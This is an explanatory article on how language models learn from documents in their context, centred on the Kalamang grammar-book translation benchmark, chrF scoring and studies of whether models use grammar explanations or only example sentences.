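# Learning from reference documents in context what pretraining left out

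## What a model knows from training and what it can learn from a document

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions with knowledge from two sources. Most of it comes from the enormous amount of text the model processes in training, before anyone uses it. The rest comes from text the user supplies with the question, such as a manual, an article, or a few worked examples. The two usually overlap. An article on photosynthesis, for example, covers a subject that appeared many thousands of times in the training text. But researchers have also tested models with documents whose contents training didn't cover, including a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and rulebooks for newly invented systems. They have also trained models on text that left out a whole subject, then given those models a document about it.

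This matters to AI safety because some developers exclude documents on dangerous subjects, such as biology relevant to weapons, from a model's training text, hoping that the model will be of little use to anyone who wants to do harm. But a user who already has such a document can paste it into the prompt, and the model may then learn from it what training left out.

### Training, tokens and the context window

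Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A training program shows the model a stretch of text from a very large corpus, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the program adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the true continuation slightly more probable. The text is split into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word; a common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Nobody enters facts by hand, but a model is better at continuing "the aorta carries blood away from the" if its weights encode something about the aorta, and over trillions of tokens the weights come to encode a great deal. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, point out that this kind of prediction reduces everything that makes a person continue a sentence one way rather than another,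 from world knowledge to mood, to a single score. A model's stored knowledge is what it can use after pretraining with no text on the subject in front of it.

The context is everything the model reads when it answers: instructions, documents, examples and earlier turns of the conversation. The context window is the most tokens the model can read at once. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 short examples. Four years later, Gemini 1.5 Pro came with a window of 128,000 tokens, and a limited group of customers could try a million-token window, according to Google's *What is a long context window?*.

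The abstract of a scientific paper is perhaps 300 tokens long. CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of learning from documents, is a fair guide to the length of manuals and written procedures. Its tasks on procedures average 8,500 tokens of input, and the longest has 58,500. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) puts the 500-page grammar of Kalamang at about 99,600 tokens. That count is roughly by words, though, and a model's tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into several pieces. In *Cartridges* (2025), selected chapters of the same book fill about 100,000 tokens, so the whole book is certainly longer. GPT-3's context window could have held about two percent of it.

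### How a document changes the answer

In-context learning means doing a task better because of material in the context, with no change to the weights. (Dou and colleagues reserve the term for learning from a few examples, and call the learning of new knowledge from a document "context learning"; the broad sense is the useful one here.)

Software splits the document and the question into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, which the model passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information to each token's list from the lists of the tokens before it, so by the last layer the list for the final word of the question includes information from the document. A second operation in each layer multiplies the result of attention by weights fixed during training. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next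 token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process for the next token.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, give an exact way of describing the document's effect. Call the document C and the last token of the question x. Write A(x) for what attention passes on when the question stands alone, A(C, x) for what it passes on when the document comes first, and W for the weights that multiply the result. Then there is a change of weights ΔW for which

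(W + ΔW) · A(x) = W · A(C, x), namely ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

A layer with the document in its context produces the same output as it would without the document but with slightly different weights. The stored weights W never actually change. Without the document, A(C, x) reduces to A(x), so the difference between them is zero and so is ΔW. The next user, if they don't supply a document, gets the model as it was after training.

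The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so it can't explain why documents help. The explanation has to lie in what pretraining put into W, and researchers disagree about how much of in-context learning is really learning. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if the pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, a prompt full of examples mostly serves to identify which task the user wants. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. If in-context learning did nothing else, a document on a subject that pretraining left out would have nothing to activate. But the proof is about examples of tasks that were already in the mixture, not a book of new facts. Brown and colleagues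 deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from scratch or recognized patterns from training, and experiments with subjects absent from pretraining are a fairly direct way to find out.

### A language of five words

Learning from a document can mean looking up a fact, imitating examples, applying rules, or carrying out a procedure. These are easy to confuse, and a toy language shows how they differ.

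Pelu, an invented language, has five words: *pemo* (dog), *tirat* (child), *sul* (fish), *kavi* (sees) and *lon* (eats). It has no word for "the", and its only word-order rule is that the object comes first, then the verb, then the subject. "The dog sees the child" is therefore *tirat kavi pemo*. A translator who mistakenly uses English order writes *pemo kavi tirat*, which is grammatical but means "the child sees the dog".

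| What the document supplies | What the context contains | Test question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact to look up | The five word pairs | What is the Pelu word for "fish"? | *sul* |
| Examples to imitate | "The dog sees the child" = *tirat kavi pemo*; "The child eats the fish" = *sul lon tirat* | Translate "The dog eats the fish" | *sul lon pemo* |
| A rule to apply | The five word pairs and the word-order rule, with no sentences | Translate "The fish sees the dog" | *pemo kavi sul* |
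| A procedure to carry out | The word pairs and these steps: find the verb; write the noun after it, then the verb, then the noun before it; if a noun is not on the list, keep the English word in capitals; end with the number of Pelu words used | Translate "The child sees the horse" | *HORSE kavi tirat 2* |

The question about "fish" tests whether the model can find a line and copy it. A correct answer to the question about the dog eating the fish is harder to interpret. The context contains parallel sentences (sentences in one language paired with their translations in another), and the model could work out the word order from them. But it could also take *sul lon tirat*, swap the last word, and be right without understanding Pelu word order. It can't do this for "The fish sees the dog" when the context has no sentences to copy from. The question about the horse adds an exception and a count,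 so a model that knows the rule still fails if it skips a step.

A real grammar book contains word lists, example sentences and explanations. If a model translates correctly after reading the whole book, we can tell very little about which of these helped. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* sorts the materials for small languages in much the same way, with word lists for vocabulary, paired sentences for usage and word order, and a grammar for the structure of the language.

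In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), Petty, Goe and Linzen tested the rule row of the table at a larger scale. They generated pairs of artificial languages, gave models only the word pairs and the rules, and asked for translations. The grammars ranged from 25 rules to nearly 10,000, counting each word pair as a rule. GPT-5 (2025) was almost perfect on the shortest sentences and smallest grammars, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars grew. Word order made a negligible difference, even when it was object-verb-subject, which under one percent of the world's languages have. The model's most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the list, leaving a word untranslated or dropping one, so at that scale it found looking words up harder than applying the rules.

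Zimmerman and colleagues instead tested whether models could follow rules for fictional languages. They described the languages in plain English, with features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and gave no sample output, so the habits a model learns from ordinary text often lead it to a wrong answer. Some models still matched complicated answer keys exactly, though others did much worse. This shows that a model can sometimes follow a description without examples to imitate, but not how often it does so with long documents.

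### Closed-book and open-book tests

To find out what a document contributed, researchers ask a model the same questions twice. The closed-book test gives it only the questions, and the open-book test adds a text that contains what it needs to answer them. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) used closed-book tests to measure how much knowledge a model has stored. Every model should score zero on Pelu closed-book, so any success with the word list in context is due to the list.

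Models can usually answer some questions about real subjects without a document. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested a family of small models called nanochat on questions that people had typed into Google, using only those whose answers appear in the models' training corpus. The best model with 2.2 billion weights answered 28% of them closed-book and 53% with a relevant passage in the context. For models with 561 million weights, the figures were around 1% and 2%. Gu and colleagues note that the smallest models gain the most in relative terms. Their score does more than double, but the comparison is rather misleading because they can hardly use the passage at all. Models learn to use documents through training, and the smallest ones here mostly lack that skill.

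### Why absence is hard to establish

A closed-book score near zero is the usual evidence that pretraining left a subject out. A model with such a score can't produce the answers, but its weights may still hold something that would help it make sense of a document on the subject.

Material meant to be left out of pretraining is sometimes in the corpus anyway. Brown and colleagues raised the concern in 2020 that text gathered from the web may include the tests researchers plan to use, since those tests are also on the web. A model can also learn about a missing language from related ones. If its corpus had plenty of Spanish but no Portuguese, it would still know something about Portuguese. Kalamang suits this kind of test partly because, as NLP News observes, it has no close relative with many speakers. Similarly, a corpus with no virology papers still contains cell biology, immunology and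 news reports about epidemics.

When a training corpus is public, anyone can search it for the answer to a question. For each question, Gu and colleagues searched nanochat's 97 million training documents and checked the 100 best matches for the literal answer. They then used another language model to discard coincidental matches, such as a page that mentions South Carolina as a basketball opponent when the question is who won the title. About two thirds of the Google questions had an answer in the corpus. On the remaining third, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights scored 0.8% closed-book, which suggests that the search worked. But "absent" only means that the answer wasn't found in the 100 documents checked for each question, and outsiders can't run this search for most commercial models.

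On a set of reading-comprehension questions, with the right passage always in context, the best 2.2-billion-weight models gave an exactly matching answer to 72% of the questions whose answers were also in the training corpus and 61% of the others. This gap is only suggestive, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty for other reasons. Still, a model's open-book score on familiar material probably overstates how well it would read about something new to it.

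Researchers have three ways to secure absence, and each has its own weak spot.

- Obscure material, like the Kalamang grammar, is real and rich, but it is public, and a later model may have trained on it.
- Invented material can't have leaked before somebody wrote it. Dou and colleagues had experts make up legal systems and programming languages, alter real documents, and add some niche recent material; without the documents, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. People invent things out of familiar parts, though, and a fictional legal system is still recognizably a legal system.
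- Removal from the corpus gives the tightest control, because the experimenters choose what the model sees. It also obliges them to pretrain a model of their own, which is expensive, and so the models tend to be small.

Anonymizing the training text can remove most of the facts a model would otherwise learn. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion weights trained on anonymized text scored 3.8% on one closed-book test of facts, while its counterpart trained on the ordinary text scored 40.3%. No anonymized model of any size scored above 4%. When the models were given the relevant passage, the anonymized models' confidence tracked their accuracy better than the ordinary models' confidence did.

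### Leaving a subject out on purpose

In data filtering, a developer uses keyword lists or an automatic classifier to remove documents on a chosen subject from the corpus before pretraining. A model pretrained on the remaining documents is called a filtered model. A stricter filter removes more of the targeted text but also more harmless text. To check whether filtering worked, researchers often test the model on proxy knowledge, which is harmless knowledge close to the hazardous subject, because a public test of the hazardous knowledge would itself be dangerous. They also measure the compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to match it on the filtered subject. At a slowdown of 100, the filtered model performs only as well on that subject as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute.

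All of this acts on stored knowledge, and a user can still put a discarded document into the context window. There are reasons to expect model size to affect both what a model stores and what it learns from the context. Larger nanochat models stored more of what they had seen, so a larger filtered model might learn more from the few documents that slip past the filter. Brown and colleagues found, across eight models from 125 million to 175 billion weights, that the benefit from examples in the context often grew with size. What does leaving a document out of training achieve if the model can still read it in context, and does the answer change as models grow?

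## Translating Kalamang with a grammar book in the prompt

The best-known test of learning from a document uses Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no written literature. The linguist Eline Visser wrote a thorough grammar of it, published as a book in 2022. A year later, Visser, Garrett Tanzer and three colleagues turned her material into a benchmark for comparing models, called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). NLP News notes that they had the permission of the Kalamang-speaking community.

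### The materials and the task

The model is given a grammar book, a word list and 375 parallel sentences. The grammar runs to about 500 pages and covers Kalamang's sounds, word forms and sentence structure. The word list pairs Kalamang words with English ones; Aycock and colleagues count 3,813 entries in their version. The parallel sentences are in addition to the examples in the book.

The makers of the benchmark also prepared shorter versions of the grammar. According to *Cartridges*, one is about 50,000 tokens long and consists of an overview chapter, a table of morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) and the complete word list. Another is twice as long and contains the chapters the makers thought most important for translating.

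The test has 50 sentences to translate from English into Kalamang and 50 to translate from Kalamang into English. A model translating into English has to work out what the Kalamang means, but it can already write good English. Translating into Kalamang requires it to produce words and endings it has hardly ever encountered outside the documents.

Visser wrote the grammar for linguists, and many of its examples are in a format that most language learners never see. An interlinear gloss gives a sentence, a piece-by-piece analysis underneath, and then a free translation. Aycock and colleagues reproduce one that begins like this:

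| bal | se | sor=at | na |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | IAM | fish=OBJ | consume |

These four words mean "The dog ate the fish". The capitals are grammatical labels. OBJ marks the fish as the thing the dog ate, and IAM means roughly "already". The equals sign shows that the marker *at* attaches to the word before it. The rest of the sentence adds "after he ate", where the verb for "consume" has the form *nan* instead of *na*.

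A model that has only a word list for translating "The dog ate the fish" can find *bal* (dog), *sor* (fish) and *na* (eat), but it may well put them in English order. The gloss shows that the verb comes after *sor* and that *sor* needs *at*. The book has more than a thousand glossed examples like this, so supplying the grammar also means supplying many translated sentences.

### How chrF scores a translation

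Hardly anyone outside the community can grade Kalamang, so researchers use software to compare a model's output with a reference translation. MTOB uses a score called chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015. It counts the runs of characters that the two sentences share, from single characters up to runs of six, and ignores spaces. For each length, precision is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the output. With P and R for their averages over the six lengths,

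chrF = 100 · 5PR / (4P + R),

which gives recall more weight than precision. A perfect match scores 100.

In the invented language Pelu, for example, the object comes first and the subject last. The reference translation of "The dog sees the child" is *tirat kavi pemo*. A model that uses English word order writes *pemo kavi tirat*, which means "the child sees the dog" in Pelu.

| Length of run | Runs in each sentence | Runs shared | Share |
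|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | 0.00 |

Both sentences have 13 letters, so precision and recall are equal and the score is the average of the last column, 49.7 out of 100. The output scores this much even though it reverses the meaning. If the model had used the right word order but written "fish" for "dog" (*tirat kavi sul*), it would have scored 62.0.

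chrF is partly sensitive to word order, because moving a word breaks up the runs that cross into the next one. The Pelu sentence lost its points on those runs. Aycock and colleagues, who object that chrF ignores word order, use chrF++ instead, which adds two shares to the average, one for single words and one for pairs of neighboring words. chrF++ doesn't help much with a sentence as short as the Pelu one. All three words match and neither pair does, so the average over eight shares is 49.8, very slightly higher than before.

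Petty and colleagues could check how misleading such scores are, because their invented grammars determine the right answer exactly. Overlap-based scores, including chrF++, strongly overstated how often the models were right. We can therefore infer little from a chrF in the fifties about how many sentences a Kalamang speaker would accept. The score is more useful for comparing two attempts by the same model on the same sentences.

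### Gemini 1.5 and its human rival

In the first round of tests, in 2023, Claude 2 did best of the models, but all of them did worse than Tanzer, the only person who took the test. According to NLP News, he read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated over several weeks, during which he could consult the parallel sentences and the internet. He was a beginner with good reference works, so his score is a much lower standard than a native speaker's would be.

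Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google announced in 2024, had a window large enough for the whole book and the other materials. In *Our next-generation model*, Google claimed that the model learned to translate from English to Kalamang about as well as a person learning from the same content. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* describes how Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, promoted the result in his posts. The Decoder's later *Gemini 1.5 Pro is now the most capable LLM on the market* attributes a stronger claim to Google, that the model can learn Kalamang and "speak it with human-like skill". MTOB tests written translation, and Google compared the model with a human learner in only one direction. Petty and colleagues reviewed both the 2023 results and Gemini's and concluded that the models fell short of the human baseline.

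Aycock and colleagues find two faults with that baseline. The learner may have picked up some Kalamang from the test itself. Anyone who spends weeks on a set of sentences can use what they notice in one to translate another, whereas a model starts over from the documents with each sentence and can't build on its earlier attempts. Learning from the test would have raised the person's score, which if anything makes Gemini's result more impressive.

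The other fault, which is more damaging to Google's claim, is that the Gemini team had the learner rate both the model's translations and his own, although he wasn't fluent. He could presumably spot an output that broke a rule in the book, but not one that followed every rule and still sounded wrong to a native speaker. He may also have preferred wording close to his own. The claim that the model translates "about as well as a person" is therefore rather weak, because it depends on one learner who also rated the translations.

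To find out whether the book helps, we need the same model's score without it, not a human baseline.

### Later models, and whether more of the book helps

*MiniMax-01* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax on its own model, makes this comparison for six models, including a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta also published scores when it released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent compilation, reproduces them. The chrF scores for translation from English into Kalamang are as follows.

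| Model | No book | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 42.2 | 39.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54.0 | 50.8 |

Half the book, together with the parallel sentences, raised the first six models' scores by 32 to 46 points. The rest of the book added about four points for the two Geminis and two for Claude. It did nothing for MiniMax's model, and Qwen-Long and both Llamas did slightly worse with it. (GPT-4o has no score because MiniMax's whole-book prompt is about 133,000 tokens long, and GPT-4o's window is 128,000.)

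With only 50 sentences, differences of two to four points may well be due to chance. If the scores of single sentences typically vary by 20 points around their average, the average of 50 has a standard error of nearly three points. The gains from the first half are more than ten times that, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. The second half may add so little because a shortened grammar can keep most of what a translator needs. The 50,000-token version, for example, still has the whole word list.

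MiniMax scored translation in the other direction, from Kalamang to English, with BLEURT, a trained model that grades how close two English sentences are in meaning. All six models scored between 30 and 34 without the book and between 53 and 62 with half of it. Qwen-Long fell from 53 to 32 when it got the whole book, hardly better than with no book, so a document can fit in a model's context window and still be too long for the model to use.

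The two Llama 4 models allow a rough comparison of sizes within a family. Scout has 109 billion weights and Maverick has 400 billion, though each uses only 17 billion of them for any one token. Maverick scored 11 or 12 points higher when translating into Kalamang and about 10 points higher when translating into English. But Meta also trained Scout on nearly twice as many tokens and trained Maverick partly to imitate a much larger model called Behemoth. Meta reported no scores without the book, so Maverick's lead could come from better use of the documents or from having learned more Kalamang in training.

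Much smaller models gain less. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on the MTOB sentences. It supplied excerpts chosen for each sentence instead of the whole book: two dictionary entries per word, a few parallel sentences and two passages from the grammar. For translation into Kalamang, the excerpts raised the score of Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion weights, from 14.7 to 25.6, and that of Llama 3.2, with 3 billion, from 14.9 to 20.1.

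Šnajdr and colleagues then trained the models to make better use of such excerpts by having them translate other languages with similar materials, using the chrF of each translation as the reward. The training included no Kalamang. Afterward, Qwen3-4B scored 34.6 on Kalamang with the excerpts but only 16.9 without them, so it had become better at using the documents and had learned almost none of the language. In the other direction, from Kalamang to English, one test sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." The trained model translated it as "Rustam sees and hears the sound" without excerpts and as "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold" with them. MiniMax saw a similar effect in a much larger model, whose Kalamang score gradually rose as the company trained it on longer and longer contexts.

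The large models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old. Petty and colleagues tested a somewhat newer model, GPT-5, on invented grammars and found that its accuracy dropped noticeably on sentences of more than twenty words. Aycock and colleagues point out that the MTOB sentences are short and easy, so even an excellent score on them wouldn't show that a model could translate a page of Kalamang.

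### Whether the models already knew some Kalamang

The Gemini team argued, in a passage that Slator quotes, that a language with so few speakers has virtually no presence on the web, so the model had to rely on its context. That is mostly right, but Aycock and colleagues count over 3,000 parallel sentences and a dictionary with over 3,000 definitions online, and the grammar itself is free to download. MiniMax searched its own pretraining data and found a very small amount of Kalamang-related material. Its model had the lowest score without the book, and MiniMax suspected that its competitors had trained on more.

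Some of the other no-book scores look high. Aycock and colleagues further trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the book's roughly 1,200 example sentences, and it then scored 18.5 into Kalamang with nothing in its context. A simple program that looked up each word in the dictionary scored 18.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.2 without extra training or a dictionary. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because Aycock and colleagues used chrF++ and pooled the two sets of test sentences, but they make it hard to assume that Claude had seen no Kalamang.

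A model can also score points in more innocent ways. Asked to translate a sentence meaning "Granny Ruslan's grandmother is still strong" without any excerpts, the small Qwen model wrote "Nina Ruslan speaks a strong word". It could copy the name from the source sentence. It also got "strong", perhaps because the Kalamang word is a loan from Malay, which would have been in the model's pretraining data.

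Contamination is likely to get worse as models are trained on newer text. The training data for Meta's Llama 4 runs to August 2024, well after the grammar and the benchmark came out. *SIEVE* (2026) still uses the benchmark but prints no example queries, to avoid leaking them.

Even so, prior knowledge can't explain the main result. MiniMax's model scored 6.0 without the book and 51.7 with half of it, while Claude went from 20.2 to 53.6, so the gap between them shrank from about 14 points to about two. If the models had mostly been recalling Kalamang from pretraining, the one that had seen the least of it should have done much worse.

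So a model can learn enough from documents in its context to produce recognizable translations of short sentences in a language that was nearly absent from its training data. The quality of those translations is less certain, because the score can be high even for reversed sentences and the human judge was himself a beginner. It's also unclear what the models were learning from. The prompts MiniMax built from the book mixed grammar explanations with hundreds of translated sentences, and a model could do fairly well by imitating the sentences and ignoring the explanations.

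## Whether models use a grammar's explanations or only its example sentences

To find out which part of the Kalamang grammar helps, Aycock and colleagues split the book and gave models each part separately. They used the book's formatting to put the glossed example sentences and the pairs of Kalamang and English words in one file, and everything else in another. By their rough count, the examples came to 18,000 tokens and the explanations to 81,000.

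Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is cheaper than Gemini 1.5 Pro, translated all 100 of the benchmark's test sentences in both directions. The scores are in chrF++.

| In the prompt | Tokens | Kalamang test words that appear in the prompt | Into Kalamang | From Kalamang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 35% | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,000 | 41% | 30.8 | 34.7 |
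| Whole book | 100,000 | 46% | 34.4 | 34.4 |

For translation into English, the examples alone did as well as the whole book, with less than a fifth of the text. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher. But when Aycock and colleagues reformatted the examples as a plain list, with each sentence followed by its gloss and translation, the examples-only score rose to 33.7 and the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

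One of the test sentences means "After planing, I use the panggut to chop the keel." Gemini translated it as "After planing, I again cut the keel" when given the examples, and as "After I planed, I went to cut the keel" when given the whole book. When given only the explanations, it produced "Desi is already here and she is asking for a drink". The Kalamang sentence begins with the word *desili*, which the model apparently misread as someone's name.

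The explanations barely helped the much smaller Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. They raised its score from 2.7 to 3.3 for translating into Kalamang and from 12.5 to 14.3 for translating into English, while the examples raised it to 9.7 and 22.1. The whole book didn't fit in the model's context window.

### How much the words alone explain

Aycock and colleagues attribute the whole book's small lead in translating into Kalamang to vocabulary. They measured each prompt's coverage, the share of distinct words in the reference translations that appeared anywhere in the prompt. In a linear fit across 17 set-ups, including prompts with word lists and extra sentences, coverage accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English.

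Their published figures for translation into Kalamang give the line

chrF++ ≈ 14.4 + 0.37 × coverage,

with coverage in percent. The whole book covers 45.7% of the Kalamang test words and the examples cover 41.4%. The difference of 4.3 percentage points is worth about 1.6 points of chrF++, which is less than half of the lead. The other two points are well within the scatter around the line, since the set-ups typically miss it by about four. So the evidence fits explanations that add nothing, but it also fits explanations that add a little.

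The 84% figure also depends on the three set-ups, out of 17, that have zero coverage. Without them, coverage accounts for only about 57% of the variation. Prompts with the same coverage can also score very differently. A plain list of all the book's example sentences, without glosses, scored 26.6 for translation into Kalamang. When Aycock and colleagues picked five of those sentences for each word to be translated, the score was 38.9, higher than with the whole book. That prompt was under a thousand tokens long. The score therefore depends on whether the model can find the relevant sentence as well as on whether the word is in the prompt.

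The explanations alone still doubled the score of a model with no documents, but this doesn't necessarily show that Gemini was using the rules, because the explanations also contain Kalamang words. Words in the running prose were kept, such as *lenget* "villager", which comes from *leng* "village", in a passage on word endings. Such passages contain 35% of the Kalamang words in the test. The line predicts a score of about 27 for that coverage, but Gemini scored only 22.6. A 9,000-token word list with no grammar gave scores of 29.1 into Kalamang and 27.9 into English.

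Aycock and colleagues also tested grammar without vocabulary, using a prompt built from Grambank, a database in which linguists record which grammatical features each language has. For example, the prompt lists Kalamang as having no definite articles and English as having them, with a long explanation of the feature. It is 68,000 tokens long and contains no Kalamang sentences. The prompt scored 10.8 and 13.9, about the same as no context. This isn't quite a fair test of the rules, because a model without Kalamang vocabulary has nothing to apply them to. But adding the same prompt to the example sentences improved the scores by only about half a point.

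So the words in the explanations are enough to account for what the explanations achieved alone. Aycock and colleagues didn't compare the explanations with a bare list of the same words, which would be needed to prove that the rules did nothing. One pair of their results suggests that the rules helped. When they added the word list and some 400 further sentences to both prompts, the whole book scored 43.7 for translation into Kalamang and the list of examples scored 40.7, although the examples covered slightly more vocabulary. But the list of examples scored half a point higher for translation into English, and the two prompts laid out the example sentences differently, which can shift a score by several points.

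Adding glosses to the plain list of sentences raised Gemini's score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7 and Llama's from 7.3 to 20.3, but made little difference for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues reasonably count glosses as part of the examples because they come attached to sentences, but glosses are grammatical information too. Their result is therefore about grammar explained in prose, and does not show that the models made no use of grammar.

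### Nepali, Guarani and a small translation model

The 100 short Kalamang test sentences are weak evidence for a general claim, so Aycock and colleagues repeated the split between explanations and example sentences with Nepali and Guarani, using a standard test of 1,012 sentences. Gemini had already learned some of both languages.

For Nepali, scores with every version of the book were within a point of scores without it, in both directions. The differences were larger for Guarani.

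| In the prompt | Into Guarani | From Guarani |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Explanations only | 19.3 | 34.5 |
| Examples only | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Whole book | 22.2 | 38.7 |

Gemini scored about seven points lower with the explanations than with no document, and the whole book also lowered its score. The examples made little difference. A long description of a language can therefore hurt performance when a model already knows some of the language.

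Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned (continued training) a translation model on the book's Kalamang sentence pairs. The model was a version of NLLB (No Language Left Behind), a family of translation models from Meta that covers about 200 languages. It has 1.3 billion weights and only translates sentences from one language into another, so it couldn't have used the book's explanations. The fine-tuning took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

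A system using only the book's example sentences scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, where Gemini did better. With about 400 more sentences, it scored 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English. Because the sentences alone are enough to match Gemini's score into Kalamang, that score isn't evidence that a system learned the grammar's rules. These results don't show what Gemini did with the explanations.

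### Tasks that are about grammar

Translation may be the wrong task for a grammar book, because linguists write grammars to describe a language rather than to teach it. Aycock and colleagues therefore tried two tasks that depend directly on grammatical knowledge.

In the first task, Gemini had to pick the real Kalamang sentence over a scrambled copy. The copy had two neighboring words swapped, two random words swapped, or all its words in random order. Guessing would be right half the time, and Gemini scored 99% or 100% on English versions of the sentences. With Kalamang, the examples matched the whole book or beat it by up to five percentage points, and they beat the explanations by up to 18. Adding the Grambank features to the examples gave the best results, up to three points above the examples alone. Gemini did poorly with every prompt when only two neighboring words were swapped.

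The second task was to write the gloss for a Kalamang sentence, given its English translation. The main score is the share of morphemes labeled correctly. The model scored 21.0% with the explanations alone, 40.1% with the whole book, 45.4% with the examples, and 46.1% with the examples and the Grambank features. The best specialized glossing program trained on the same book scored 45.2%.

Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical information when the task calls for it and the information is in a suitable form. The evidence for this is rather weak, because the test has 447 words and the Grambank features beat the examples by 0.7 points, a difference of a few morphemes. The harm from the prose explanations is larger and more consistent. Even on tasks about grammar, adding them to the examples made the results worse or left them unchanged.

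The evidence that explanations help is stronger for languages that models know well. In *Explain-then-Process* (2025), a model writes an explanation of a grammatical rule, and the same model or a smaller one then reads it before judging which of two sentences is correct. This improved judgments in English, Chinese and Russian. But the explanation may only have prompted the model to use knowledge it already had, as the paper's introduction suggests.

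### Other grammars and larger prompts

In *Back to School*, Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) had GPT-4-turbo translate between English and 16 other languages using dictionary entries and parallel sentences, with and without a grammar book. When translating out of English, the model did best without the book for 13 of the 16 languages, and adding the book lowered the average score from 30.3 to 26.7. When translating into English, it did best with the book for six languages and with no reference material for another six.

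For Kalamang, one of the 16, the book lowered the score for translation out of English from 41.9 to 37.3 but raised the score into English from 27.6 to 34.8, a gain that Aycock and colleagues didn't see. But the two studies made different comparisons. Hus and Anastasopoulos added a whole book, including its examples, to a prompt with only a few selected sentences, whereas Aycock and colleagues added explanations to examples that were already there. A thousand new example sentences could well account for a gain of seven points. This fits Hus and Anastasopoulos's finding that books tended to help most for languages with fewer than about a thousand publicly available parallel sentences. Many of the books were also imperfect scans, with stray page numbers and broken tables, so the model may have gotten less from them than it would have from clean copies.

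In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), Shaw, Mee and colleagues first reran the Kalamang translation test with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. Its chrF score for translation into Kalamang was 17.4 with no documents, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. Adding the grammar to the parallel sentences thus raised the score by only 1.5 points, half the standard error.

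They then turned to Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak, mainly in northeastern Nigeria. Its main reference grammar, from 1981, existed only on paper until they scanned it, so they could be fairly confident that no model had trained on it. The book has more than 300,000 tokens, and they extracted 2,001 parallel sentences from it. They suspected that explanations might help with sentences unlike the ones in the book, because a model with no similar sentence to imitate would need the rules. To test this, they had native speakers translate two sets of new sentences, one built from dictionary words and the other about health and humanitarian aid. They gave the model a dictionary or a glossary in every case.

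The explanations didn't improve the scores. On the dictionary set, the scores were 19.2 with the 2,001 sentences extracted from the book and 17.7 with the whole book. On the humanitarian set, which should have favored the rules, they were 24.3 and 23.4. The gap was wider on easy sentences from a language course, at 32.6 to 27.4. The whole book contains the same sentences, so the rest of its text appears to have lowered the scores slightly.

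Shaw and colleagues also had people judge the translations, which is rare in this field. Native speakers translated the model's Kanuri back into English without seeing the original. A judge then compared the result with a native speaker's translation that had gone through the same process. On the dictionary set, the judge preferred the model's version in about one pair in seven when the model used only the sentences, and in one pair in ten when it used the whole book. With around 100 pairs of each kind, this difference could be due to chance, but the automatic scores also favored using only the sentences. Both rates are low, and most of the translations were clearly worse than a native speaker's.

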